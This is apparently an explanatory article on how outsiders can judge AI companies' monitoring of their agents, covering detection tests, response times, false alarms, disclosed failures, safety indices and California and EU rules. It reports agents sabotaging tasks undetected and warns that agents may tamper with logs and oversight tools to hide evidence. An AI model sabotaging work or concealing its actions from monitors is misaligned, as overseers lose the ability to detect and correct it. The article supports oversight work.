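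Companies can measure the detection rate with planted cases. They might insert a recording of an agent stealing a password into the monitor's ordinary work, or instruct a model to sabotage a task and see whether anyone notices. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its true detection rate for cases like those could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. The choice of cases matters even more, since clumsy thefts are easier to spot than slightly bad code. The most convincing test would use cases written by outsiders and unknown to the monitoring team.

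Both companies publish some information about such tests. Anthropic's August report spends about three pages evaluating the automated monitoring that reviews agents' work afterward. OpenAI admits that its monitors missed some of Astra's sabotage, and it is useful to have that failure disclosed.

Detection helps only if someone responds in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report in which the company's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. Stopping the agent took another two and a half hours, and most of that delay came before the decision to stop it. A delay of this length could matter a lot, because hackers using Claude in one of the ShinyHunters attacks needed only about three hours to take over a company's cloud systems.

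Because a single incident may not be typical, companies could publish both their median and slowest response times for serious alerts. The median alone may not show that an alert went unreviewed over a weekend. Response time matters less for safeguards that block an action before it happens, such as a sandbox, which isolates an agent from other systems. Anthropic's report lists both safeguards that block actions and ones that depend on someone responding to an alert.

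The false-alarm rate shows whether the company can realistically take its alerts seriously. If its agents complete a million harmless tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, that makes 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes per review, the company needs about 21 people working full days just to dismiss them. It will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which also lowers the detection rate. A detection rate therefore means little unless the company also reports the false-alarm rate at the same setting and actually uses that setting.

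Outsiders also need access to failures, including misbehaviour the company discovered by accident or much too late. They can't tell from a list of successful detections what those have in common with the cases that got through. METR's October review is the best evidence for this, because seeing the withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

| Measure | Public evidence | Main weakness |
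|---|---|---|
| Coverage | METR's estimate for OpenAI of roughly 75% to 94% | It predates OpenAI's changes |
| Detection of planted cases | Anthropic's evaluations of its monitoring, and OpenAI's tests of Astra | The companies designed or selected the tests |
| Response time | OpenAI's account of individual incidents | A few cases don't show the usual time or the longest |
| False alarms | Neither company appears to publish a regular figure | Outsiders can't tell how costly the detection rate is |
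| Failures | Incident reports from OpenAI and lapses disclosed by Anthropic | The companies decide which cases to publish |

Even good figures go out of date when a company changes its models or monitors. Rein warns that agents may also learn to tamper with the logs and tools that people use to check on them. The recent incidents were easier to notice because they left plenty of evidence. An agent that hid the evidence of its actions would make every measure in the table look better than it should.

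### Scores based on public documents

Several organisations compare companies without inside access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, asks experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Such an index can cover many companies, including those that would never give METR that access, and a poor grade can push a company to publish a missing policy.

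Grading whether a policy works is much harder. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores disclosure directly. Under the criteria in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for example, a company can earn a point by naming the software it uses to collect web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out. If an index gave a similar point for publishing a monitor's detection rate, a company that reported 40% would score the same as one that reported 95%.

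Public scores are therefore best at identifying companies that disclose very little and poor at ranking those that disclose a lot, because the deciding evidence may be in what each company withheld. Graders who had only the public version of Anthropic's risk report would probably have rated the company's monitoring higher than METR did.

### What the law requires

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

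The California act requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved in evaluating a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU code commits companies that sign it to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. There are exceptions, for example if a model is similar to one that the company has already shown to be safe, or if the company looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

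Neither set of rules clearly gives outsiders a right to inspect how a company monitors its own agents. METR's work inside Anthropic and the four assessors' work inside OpenAI depend on agreements that each company could decline to renew.
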